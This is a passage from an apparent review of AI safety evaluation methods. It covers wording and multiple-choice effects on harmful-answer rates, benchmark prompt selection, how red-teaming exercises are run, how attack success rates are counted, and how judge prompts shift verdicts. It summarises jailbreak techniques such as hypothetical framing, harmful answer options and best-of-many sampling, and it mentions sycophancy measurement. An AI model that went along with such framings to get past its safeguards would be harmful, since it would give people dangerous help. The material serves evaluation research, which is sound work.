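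The participants took two base prompts each from MASK and APE and three for sycophancy. They used GPT-4o mini to produce 26 variations of the prompts. Some variations changed surface features, such as typing errors and formatting, while others changed tone, sentiment or framing, in some cases with weaker and stronger versions. The participants then ran 14 models of widely differing ability. Each model answered every base prompt 20 times, to show how much its behaviour varied by chance, and every variation 4 times. Language models scored the answers as yes or no for honesty and persuasion, and on a scale from 0 to 1 for sycophancy.

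The data did not support the participants' expectations that more capable models would be less affected by wording, or that changes of tone or framing would have larger effects than typing errors. A variation that raised one model's score often lowered another's, and effects that were consistent in one test rarely appeared in the others. Many baseline scores were also close to 0 or 1, so they had little room to move in one direction.

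Hypothetical framing was the exception, consistently raising sycophancy scores. The effect was larger in less capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that relationship. Wording also seemed to change scores in less consistent ways. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more between differently worded versions of a prompt than between repeats of the same prompt. The evidence for this was weaker in MASK and APE.

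The small number of base prompts is the main reason for caution. Repeating a prompt reduces the error from chance variation in a model's answers, but it can't show how the effect would differ for another prompt. Suppose the effect of hypothetical framing varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and individual answers to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. With *B* base prompts and *R* answers to each, and leaving aside error in the baseline, the standard error of the average effect is

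√(0.2²/*B* + 0.3²/(*B* × *R*)).

Three prompts with four answers each give a standard error of 0.14. Collecting unlimited answers to the same three prompts would reduce it only to 0.12. Twelve prompts with one answer each would reduce it to 0.10, still with 12 answers in total.

Running 14 models doesn't solve this, because they all received the same three sycophancy prompts. If something peculiar to those prompts made models more likely to agree when the wording was hypothetical, every model could show the effect. The participants also tested 26 variations on three tests, so about four of the 78 average effects would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance alone. Earlier researchers had used hypothetical framing to get past safeguards, which gives some independent support for its effect. But the study is better evidence that wording can affect alignment tests than of how large any particular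 effect is.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple choice had a far larger effect than paraphrasing. For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and translated them into English. There were 60 questions each on public disorder, deception of institutions, violence, fraud and privacy. Every question had four answers to choose from, all harmful, with no option to refuse.

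Fourteen models received each question in seven formats. The first was an open question. The second added the answer options, and the third described the task as multiple choice. In the fourth, the models had to pick the most likely option, and in the fifth they had to choose an option and explain their choice. The sixth added a request for a concrete procedure, and the seventh added a request for a better method.

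Chen and colleagues counted an answer as severe if it contained executable steps or substantially lowered the barrier to causing harm, but not if it gave only an option letter. The average rate of severe answers in Chinese rose from 4.7 percent with the open question to 53.4 percent with the fifth format, and in English from 5.0 to 51.7 percent. It fell to 31.6 percent in Chinese and 44.1 percent in English with the seventh format, perhaps because an explicit request for a procedure made the harm more obvious.

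The options caused much of the increase. When the researchers removed them but still asked GPT-4o to answer and explain, its attack success rate in Chinese fell from 31.0 to 8.7 percent. Removing the request for an explanation hardly changed the rate. In four models, the severe rate ranged from 26.7 to 71.0 percent with harmful options and fell to 2 percent or less when the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, even though the question remained harmful.

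The multiple-choice version contains four harmful methods that the open question doesn't, so it breaks the rule that both versions should keep the same entities and actions, and it's hard to say that only the form changed. A model that explains a method the user has already supplied may also give less new help than one that comes up with the method itself. The result is still relevant to products that make a model pick from a fixed list, but it doesn't show that the same model would give such help in an ordinary conversation.

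Adding a refusal option to a test can also reveal that two models with similar scores differ greatly in how readily they refuse. In the English version of the fifth format, the attack success rate was 66.0 percent for Qwen3-Max and 70.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When Chen and colleagues added a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", the rate fell to 1.0 percent for Qwen3-Max but only to 64.7 percent for the Llama model.

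### Leading and urgent questions in medicine

Medical questions allow a cleaner test of framing, because researchers can hold the evidence constant. For *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built 6,614 pairs of questions from systematic reviews of clinical trials. One question in each pair was worded in favour of a treatment ("Does X work for Y?") and the other against it ("Does X not work for Y?"). Eight models answered both questions, with the same trial summaries provided each time. A separate model judged whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

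When the framing of a question changed, the two answers agreed in 72.0 percent of pairs, compared with 76.2 percent when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even without a change of wording, and framing added about four percentage points. In four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view, the gap grew to almost eight points (78.4 against 70.7 percent). Using everyday language instead of technical terms made no detectable difference.

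The framing effect is too consistent across thousands of pairs to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. The baseline repeated only the positive questions. Negative questions could produce more erratic answers, which would lower agreement even if the models did not lean towards the user's view. A second baseline, with each negative question asked twice, would help to separate these explanations.

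Yun and colleagues also included a question that began "I need to decide quickly." Both the positive and the negative version contained this sentence, so comparing them shows how models respond to leading questions under time pressure. Measuring the effect of the time pressure itself would require asking the same question with and without the sentence.

Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested small, older models with 200 synthetic patient questions. Doshi reports that prompts inviting medical instructions, such as "Is there anything I should stop or start taking?", substantially raised a score for risky language, but gives no figures for the increase. The score adds points for words such as "start", "stop" and "immediately", and for advice to go to the emergency room. A question about what to start or stop will produce more of those words, and sensible advice to a patient with chest pain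 would also score as risky. The result shows that prompts can change the score, but not that the advice became more dangerous.

The system prompt and details about the user can also change a model's answers, and rewording the judge's instructions can change the verdicts on those answers.

### Which requests are on the list

Besides choosing the wording and form of their prompts, evaluators have to decide what to ask. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's safeguards. The prompts were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. Even without a jailbreak, the reported success rates ranged from 31 to 52 percent depending on the model, and reached 80 to 94 percent for some kinds of violation.

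Many of the prompts Chu and colleagues used were harmless. They included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Among the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues counted one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly acceptable. A model that refused only the clear violation would have an attack success rate of 90 percent. The rates above 80 percent that Chu and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category are therefore weak evidence that either model was unsafe.

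Other lists have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorts 390 requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench into 296 that are clearly harmful, 29 with both good and bad uses, 33 that only break a policy, and 32 that aren't harmful. About a quarter of the requests are therefore not clearly harmful.

Results also depend on who writes the prompts. Chen and colleagues had three language models write additional multiple-choice questions in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4's highest attack success rate in any format was 5.7 percent on the questions written by people, but 57.0, 95.7 and 99.7 percent on those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5, respectively. GPT-5's rate rose from 1.7 percent on the human questions to 82.7 percent on its own. The machine-written questions may have been subtler, or closer to the border of what is harmful, so the higher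 rates don't necessarily mean the models became less safe. But a low rate on one list may be a poor guide to the rate on another, even when both have the same number of questions and the same format.

### Benchmark prompts and ordinary use

Kaur compared two widely used lists of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. One method compared the distinctive words in each text, and the other used a neural network to compare their meanings. The benchmark prompts were more similar to each other (0.18 on average by the first method and 0.19 by the second) than to the user queries (0.057 and 0.055). Because the test prompts resemble each other so closely, 500 of them may also provide less information than 500 unrelated ones.

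On two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench differed from each other roughly as much as they differed from the user queries. Evaluators who replace one with the other may therefore change the test considerably, even though both are presented as lists of harmful requests.

Harmful requests can be expected to differ from ordinary ones, and the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A benchmark's prompts could be far from everyday use and very close to what criminals send, as its designers would want. Kaur makes this point and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check the resemblance. The comparison does show that a benchmark's harm rate cannot be read as the rate that ordinary users would encounter. A model could refuse every request in a benchmark and still cause harm in response to requests that the benchmark leaves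 out.

### Differences between kinds of harm

An overall score also depends on how many prompts test each kind of harm. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in May and June 2025 with a tool from Contreras's company, Aymara. The tool generated 25 prompts for each of ten written policies and scored the answers. Contreras removed 24 prompts whose answers the tool had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

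| Kind of harm | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2 | 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
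| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

The highest and lowest average scores for a kind of harm are 71 points apart, about twice the 34-point gap between the best and worst models' overall scores. Claude Haiku 3.5, the best model overall, gave safe answers to only 45.5 percent of the privacy prompts, while Command R, the worst, gave safe answers to 90.9 percent of the misinformation prompts. Leaving out the privacy prompts alone would raise the average across all models from 73.2 to 78.7 percent.

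Each score depends on the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the policy as well as the models' behaviour, so these gaps don't prove that models handle misinformation well and privacy badly. Some of the misinformation prompts asked whether the moon landing was staged or the Earth is flat, which are easy questions for a current model. The privacy policy forbade writing anything falsely attributed to a real person, which some developers might accept as satire. For sexual content, Contreras gave the tool extra instructions to produce more challenging prompts.

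### How reweighting can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A writes hate speech in response to 2 percent of requests for it and gives unsafe medical advice in response to 20 percent of risky medical questions. For model B, the rates are 8 and 10 percent. A test for a social network, a test for a pharmacy and a general benchmark would each weight the two kinds of request differently, so they could rank the models differently.

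| Evaluator | Share of hate speech requests | Share of medical requests | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 80% | 20% | 5.6% | 8.4% | A |
| General benchmark | 50% | 50% | 11.0% | 9.0% | B |
| Pharmacy | 10% | 90% | 18.2% | 9.8% | B |

Both models are the same in every row. If *w* is the share of hate speech requests, model A's overall rate is 2*w* + 20(1 − *w*) percent and model B's is 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*) percent. The two rates are equal at *w* = 0.625, so model A has the lower rate when hate speech makes up more than 62.5 percent of the requests, and model B does when it makes up less.

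Such a reversal is possible only when each model has the lower rate for one kind of request, because a model with the lower rate for both would come out ahead under any weighting. If an evaluator publishes the rate for each kind of harm, the pharmacy and the social network can apply their own weights. This works only if the test prompts of each kind resemble the ones they expect to receive.

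## Red teaming: who attacks, under what instructions, and how success is counted

In red teaming, the attackers usually write their own prompts and change them in response to the model's answers, whereas a benchmark's prompts are written before the test begins. The result therefore depends on who the attackers are and what the organisers tell them to look for. It also depends on how many attempts they make and whether one successful attempt is enough to count a goal as reached.

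### How an exercise runs

Organisers start with a brief. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions the brief should answer, such as which version of the model the team will test, which safeguards it already has, how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. Organisers should also decide whether they want a few examples of weaknesses, a broad search for them, or an assessment of one particular weakness.

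Organisers then recruit the attackers. The same researchers examined six exercises with public reports, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. Some organisers chose experts in fields such as national security or medicine, and some of these experts received a version of the model without its safeguards. Others used a crowd, either paid online workers or visitors to an event, and some had language models do the attacking. In automated audits, a model may also simulate the setting in which the target model works. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release.

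*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes the later steps in unusual detail. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot that the paper doesn't name. For each conversation, a program filled in an instruction template with up to five items: the rule the tester should get the chatbot to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target. The organisers suggested 10 to 15 turns, and the average conversation had about 16. The tester then recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other.

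Two other people read each conversation, rated it on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more steps, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before rating it. The organisers kept all three ratings. They paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush, and let people rest or opt out of tasks.

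Other exercises follow different rules. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. Human attackers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. One study paid participants $38, and another paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours of attacks on computer systems. Meta limited messages to 30 words in an early chatbot exercise, which ruled out attacks that need long messages. Organisers often forbid human attackers from doing certain things, such as taking destructive actions, but they commonly tell attacking models to ignore ethical limits because the models might otherwise refuse to attack.

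Red-teaming results become harder to review as an exercise grows. One organiser told interviewers that a competition had produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Programs therefore do much of the grading, and they introduce errors of their own.

What happens after a red-teaming exercise is often unclear. All six exercises in the 2024 review found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only three resulted in published examples of harmful behaviour, including one for which Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks. The companies may have done more in private, since the review relied on what they had disclosed.

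### Exploration and measurement

In open exploration, attackers look for failures that nobody has seen before. They drop approaches that don't work and return to those that do. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the success rate hard to interpret. Suppose a tester fails 40 times, discovers a weakness, and uses it in 60 more attempts, of which 50 succeed. The success rate is 50 percent, but the tester has found only one weakness, and the rate would have been zero if the session had ended after 40 attempts.

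To measure a success rate, organisers have to fix the goals and number of attempts in advance, and record failures as well as successes. Otherwise the attackers' preferences affect the figures. In an Anthropic exercise with crowd workers, some people with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Success counts for each kind of harm in such an exercise partly reflect how quickly attackers can find it.

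Feffer, Sinha and colleagues complained in 2024 that the term "red teaming" covered both activities and much else. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The order did not specify which flaws to look for, who should look for them, with what resources, or how to report them. The researchers warned that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". They still saw some value in the exercises, because in all six cases they studied, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

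They also surveyed 104 research papers and classified 69 of them as dealing only with harms on which people may disagree, such as hate speech. They thought this took attention away from harms that everyone condemns. Their division is debatable because they put phishing material among the outputs that no model should produce, although it can be useful for training staff.

Since then, researchers have developed better ways to describe an exercise. Feffer, Qian and colleagues identify thirteen ways in which instructions differ, including length, examples, time limits and the expertise required. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model that organisers can use to define what a success rate estimates. But in practice, some organisers publish their full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

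### Who attacks

Experts and crowds tend to find different problems. In the six exercises, crowd members concentrated on harms they could produce quickly, so harms that take more skill may have gone untested. Experts had more time and examined fewer risks in more depth, but the risks they examined depended largely on which experts the organisers chose.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for many different ones that work. The other two saw it as a classification task, in which they compare the model's output with labels for harmful and harmless content.

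The researchers attribute the first view to training in reinforcement learning (where programs learn by trial and error) and the second to training in language processing. The evidence for this is thin, because at least twelve of the fourteen interviewees who described themselves as specialists in language models or language processing also took the search view.

The interviews are better evidence of what these specialists leave out. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, so they would miss failures that develop over a conversation. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. One mostly selected prompts about illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another worked with his team on a collection about social stigmas, and they kept only those that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

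People who reused a collection of prompts usually adopted its definition of harm too. Exceptions included one interviewee who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Access to models also limits who can attack. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models after the company's systems flagged the laboratory's red teaming as a violation of the terms of use.

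Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so company teams may work quite differently.

Language and local knowledge affect what attackers notice. One interviewee asked a model in English and in Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would harm his eyesight. The English answer was that it would inevitably ruin his vision, with a sarcastic remark about going blind. The Chinese answer was that he shouldn't worry and should keep using the phone. A team that tests in one language would see only one of these faults. Another interviewee, who was living abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from his home country's.

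STAR directly tested whether attackers' backgrounds matter. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between their success rates. They had expected members to know the stereotypes that real abusers use, but success rates don't measure how realistic an attack is.

Background mattered more when people rated the conversations. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The paper gives the combined rate for outsiders as 30 percent in the text but 39 percent in a table. Its results support choosing raters from the targeted group, at least for hate speech, but give little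 reason to choose attackers that way.

### What attackers are told to look for

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used a program to sort them into 20 groups by similarity. The table shows the percentage of each source's conversations in each of six groups.

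| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Account passwords and security | 0.2 | 12.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |

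STAR's testers concentrated on bias and medicine, as their instructions required. The researchers point out that the looser instructions in the other two exercises did not lead to broader coverage. They think those testers concentrated on subjects the organisers had not prioritised, such as malicious acts. Anthropic's instructions may have had more influence than this suggests, because they gave four example topics, including asking for help with something illegal.

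None of the three exercises came close to matching the mix of subjects in the flagged conversations. Some of the differences could have other causes, since the exercises involved different models and the style of a model's answers can affect how a program groups them. Still, any of the first three columns would give a badly misleading picture of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

In an experiment reported in November 2026, Feffer, Qian and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly. They took five sets of instructions for human attackers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three harms (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. The broad version named only the harm, the intermediate one named a subtype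 such as loss of life, and the specific one added an example, such as instructions for making a named poison.

This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model then acted as the attacker, writing 100 prompts from each set and refining them with a published automatic method. The researchers ran 22,500 attacks on five openly available models, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the success rates in percent.

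| Harm | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2 | 18.9 | 15.3 |
| Physical harm | 14.6 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Psychological harm | 20.7 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| All three | 18.3 | 16.1 | 17.3 |

According to the paper's summary, broad and specific instructions both had higher success rates than intermediate ones. This is true of the combined figures, but only because of the results for psychological harm. For the other two harms, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. One likely reason is that some models have strong safeguards on certain subjects. GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, had a success rate of 13.9 percent for broadly described physical harm and about 5 percent for the two more detailed versions.

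Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples (21.7 percent, against 14.4 percent without) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1 percent, against 18.7 percent without a definition). The success rate was 18.0 percent for short instructions, 14.9 percent for medium-length ones and 19.2 percent for long ones.

These last results are weaker evidence than the number of attacks suggests. The researchers assigned the harm and the level of detail, but they didn't assign length, examples or definitions, which came from the original instructions. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's instructions contained examples, so the test of examples compares two sets of instructions with three others. The UK institute's instructions also defined the harms and were more than twice as long as any of the others. Any other difference between the five texts could explain the results.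 The statistical model allows for some variation between the original texts, but it can't do this well with only five. It also has no term for differences among the 45 rewritten versions, so the very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

The study takes its title from a finding in psychology that people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. Asking for psychological harm instead of physical harm changes the problem itself. Length, examples and definitions are closer to framing in the psychological sense, but the researchers didn't assign them.

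They estimate that a typical change in the harm named multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. From a starting rate of 17 percent, changing the harm would raise success to about 20 percent, and changing the model to about 21 percent. They conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. But that conclusion rests on three harms and five openly available models. When the researchers added a more advanced commercial model, attacks on it succeeded less often throughout, so a more varied group of models might well have made the choice of model look more important.

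The main patterns reappeared when the commercial model wrote the instructions and attacks, so they are less likely to be specific to one attacker. No one has tested whether people would respond to the instructions in the same way, even though all five sets were written for people.

### One attempt or many

Published papers use "attack success rate" for both one-shot and best-of-*K* success. One-shot success is the share of goals that attackers reach with one attempt per goal, and best-of-*K* success is the share for which at least one of *K* attempts works.

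The gap between them can be enormous. Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the probability that at least one of *K* = 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. The attack would almost always reach its goal even though the model would refuse 99 times out of 100. The table shows how quickly the probability of at least one success grows.

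| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |

A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks a random 1 percent of safe answers as harmful, 392 safe answers to a request would almost certainly include at least one that is counted as a successful attack.

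Because *p* differs from one goal to the next, putting an average one-shot rate into the formula gives only an upper limit on the best-of-*K* rate, and the true rate may be far lower. Suppose two models each have a one-shot rate of 20 percent over 100 requests. The first always helps with 20 of the requests and never with the other 80, while the second helps one time in five on every request. With 49 attempts at each request, the first model's rate stays at 20 percent and the second's rises to almost 100 percent.

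The more useful count depends on which attacker the evaluators have in mind. Someone with a program and an account might well make 392 attempts, but a person typing into a chatbot probably wouldn't. The attacker also has to recognise the answer that worked. This is easy for an insult but much harder for technical instructions, since a novice may not be able to pick the one correct version out of hundreds. A best-of-*K* rate measures how often at least one of *K* answers was harmful, which may be higher than the attacker's chance of benefiting from one.

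A third way to count is to report how often the best single wording works. Suppose attackers try three standard wordings on 100 goals, and each wording works for 20 goals, with no overlap. At least one wording works for 60 percent of the goals, but the best single wording works for only 20 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the name "Top-1" for the first figure and others for the second. If evaluators choose the best wording using the same goals on which they report its success, its success rate will tend to be too high, because they may have picked a wording that happened to suit those goals.

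### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that mixed two of these counts. Huang and colleagues had compared their attack method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

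For Generation Exploitation, they collected eight answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings, or 392 answers per request. One classifier picked the most promising answer and a second one judged it. For GCG, they collected only one answer per request. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore roughly a best-of-392 success rate, while GCG's 0.31 is the success rate for a single answer. The first classifier could overlook a harmful answer among the 392, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that this made only a modest difference.

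The two numbers can't show which method is better, because the methods didn't get the same number of attempts. Generation Exploitation might still have done better if they had. GCG produces 500 versions of each attack as it runs, so the researchers could have tested 392 of them and counted a goal as reached if any worked.

To find out how much the settings contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Llama 2 and the original 100 requests, collecting 49 answers to each request under every combination of settings. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, where the choice of words is most random. The best-of-49 rate, however, rose with the temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from practically zero to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out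 in the one-shot average but had a large effect over 49 attempts, as in the example of the two models with the same 20 percent rate. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings therefore came from trying many times.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repeating the same request. They used the 160 requests with which Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, many of them allowed about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had reached a success rate of 88 percent, and most of the others less than 60 percent. The unmodified requests had succeeded 31 percent of the time, but Chu and colleagues had sent each of those only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high temperature, at least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests.

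They used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, although they expected the two judges to mostly agree. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless, so 0.83 is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was, and Llama 2 is too old for the figure to be a guide to current models. The result does show that a single plain request is the wrong baseline for a method that gets 50 attempts. Anyone who proposes a new attack based on its best-of-*K* rate should show that it beats *K* plain requests.

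### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that a comparison of success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (the estimands) must be ones whose difference would support the claim being made. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must be a sound measurement of its estimand.

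The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG fails the first condition, because the two figures would measure different things even with a perfect judge and an unlimited supply of requests.

Comparisons between kinds of harm are often invalid because the requests may differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing kinds of harm makes sense if both sets of requests come from real use of the system. The result then shows which kind of harm the model produces at a higher rate when users ask for it, but not that the model is more vulnerable to that kind in an absolute sense.

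The second condition fails when the requests or the judge don't match the definition of harm, as with Chu and colleagues' requests on political activities. A judge can also make more mistakes with one model's answers than with another's, so that equally safe models get different results.

Using the same procedure for both models is not enough to satisfy the conditions. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the benchmark's prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. Evaluators comparing abusive language in English and French need a common definition, but they will have to use different prompts and perhaps different judges.

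Success rates from the experiment on instructions are harder to compare. The experiment used the same attacker, judge and number of prompts for each of the 45 sets of instructions, so it counted successes consistently. But the attacker wrote new prompts from each set. A higher success rate for instructions with examples could mean that the examples led to better attacks, or that they led to milder requests which the models were more willing to answer. The rates are comparable for predicting what an exercise with those instructions would report, but learning which instructions best expose serious weaknesses would also require checking that the requests were equally harmful.

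Researchers can sometimes repair a mismatch in the number of attempts if they have kept every answer. Suppose a log contains 50 answers to one request, drawn under the same settings, and two of them are harmful. The chance that ten answers picked at random from the log include at least one of the two is

1 − (40 × 39) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.36.

Averaging this figure over all requests gives an estimated best-of-10 rate, which evaluators can compare with another team's. They can't calculate this rate if the log records only that the request "succeeded". Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. The researchers had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

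Neither condition applies when red teaming aims to find examples, as Chouldechova and colleagues accept. A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal a customer's address has found a fault, even if the approach is unusual or rarely works. Drawing a conclusion from a search that finds nothing requires a separate argument.

Red teaming can also be a qualitative step before automated, quantitative tests, as Anthropic has described. If testers discover that a chatbot reveals addresses to people who claim to be relatives, evaluators can write a new set of such requests, decide how many attempts to allow, and measure how often the chatbot reveals an address. The requests need to be new because those that led to the discovery have already worked at least once, and including them would probably make the rate too high.

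## Who or what decides that an answer is harmful

To measure how often a chatbot reveals people's addresses, evaluators have to decide what counts as revealing one. A full street address clearly counts. A street name without a number, or an address the model made up, is harder to classify. The success criterion, the rule for what counts as harmful, should settle such cases. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the judge that applies the criterion is often a poor stand-in for it.

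Two judges may disagree because one of them misapplied the rule, or because the rule doesn't cover the case. Suppose someone asks for the first chapter of a recent novel, and the model paraphrases it scene by scene. One judge marks the answer as harmless because it contains no copied sentences. The other marks it as harmful because they think readers could use it instead of buying the book. If the criterion is "copies at least 50 consecutive words", the second judge is wrong. If it is "could replace the original for a reader", the first judge is probably wrong. If the judges were told only to mark harmful answers, nobody can say that either made a mistake.

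### Twelve prompts for the same judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording of a language-model judge's instructions affects its verdicts. Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench once, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the answers under 12 different prompts, giving almost 29,000 verdicts. Every prompt defined harm the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour described in the request.

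Half of the prompts told the judge to split each answer into claims and assess them one by one, while the other half asked for a single overall assessment. Half also gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator, and the rest only described the task. For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions intended to mean the same thing. The table shows harmful-response rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

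| Target model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference | Largest difference between versions of one combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Most of the variation came from surface wording. Asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average rate only from 10.7 to 13.6 percent, and leaving out the persona raised it from 11.4 to 12.9 percent. Three supposedly equivalent wordings could differ by far more. DeepSeek V3's rate was 31.8 percent when the judge was told to "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric", 20.3 percent with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based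 evaluation", and 37.5 percent with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

The third version gave the highest rate in all four combinations for every model except MiniMax M2, so the effect is unlikely to be random, but it's hard to see why its opening instructions would make a judge stricter. Zhang's appendix includes only the opening instructions and describes the rest of each prompt as having the same structure, so small differences there may have contributed.

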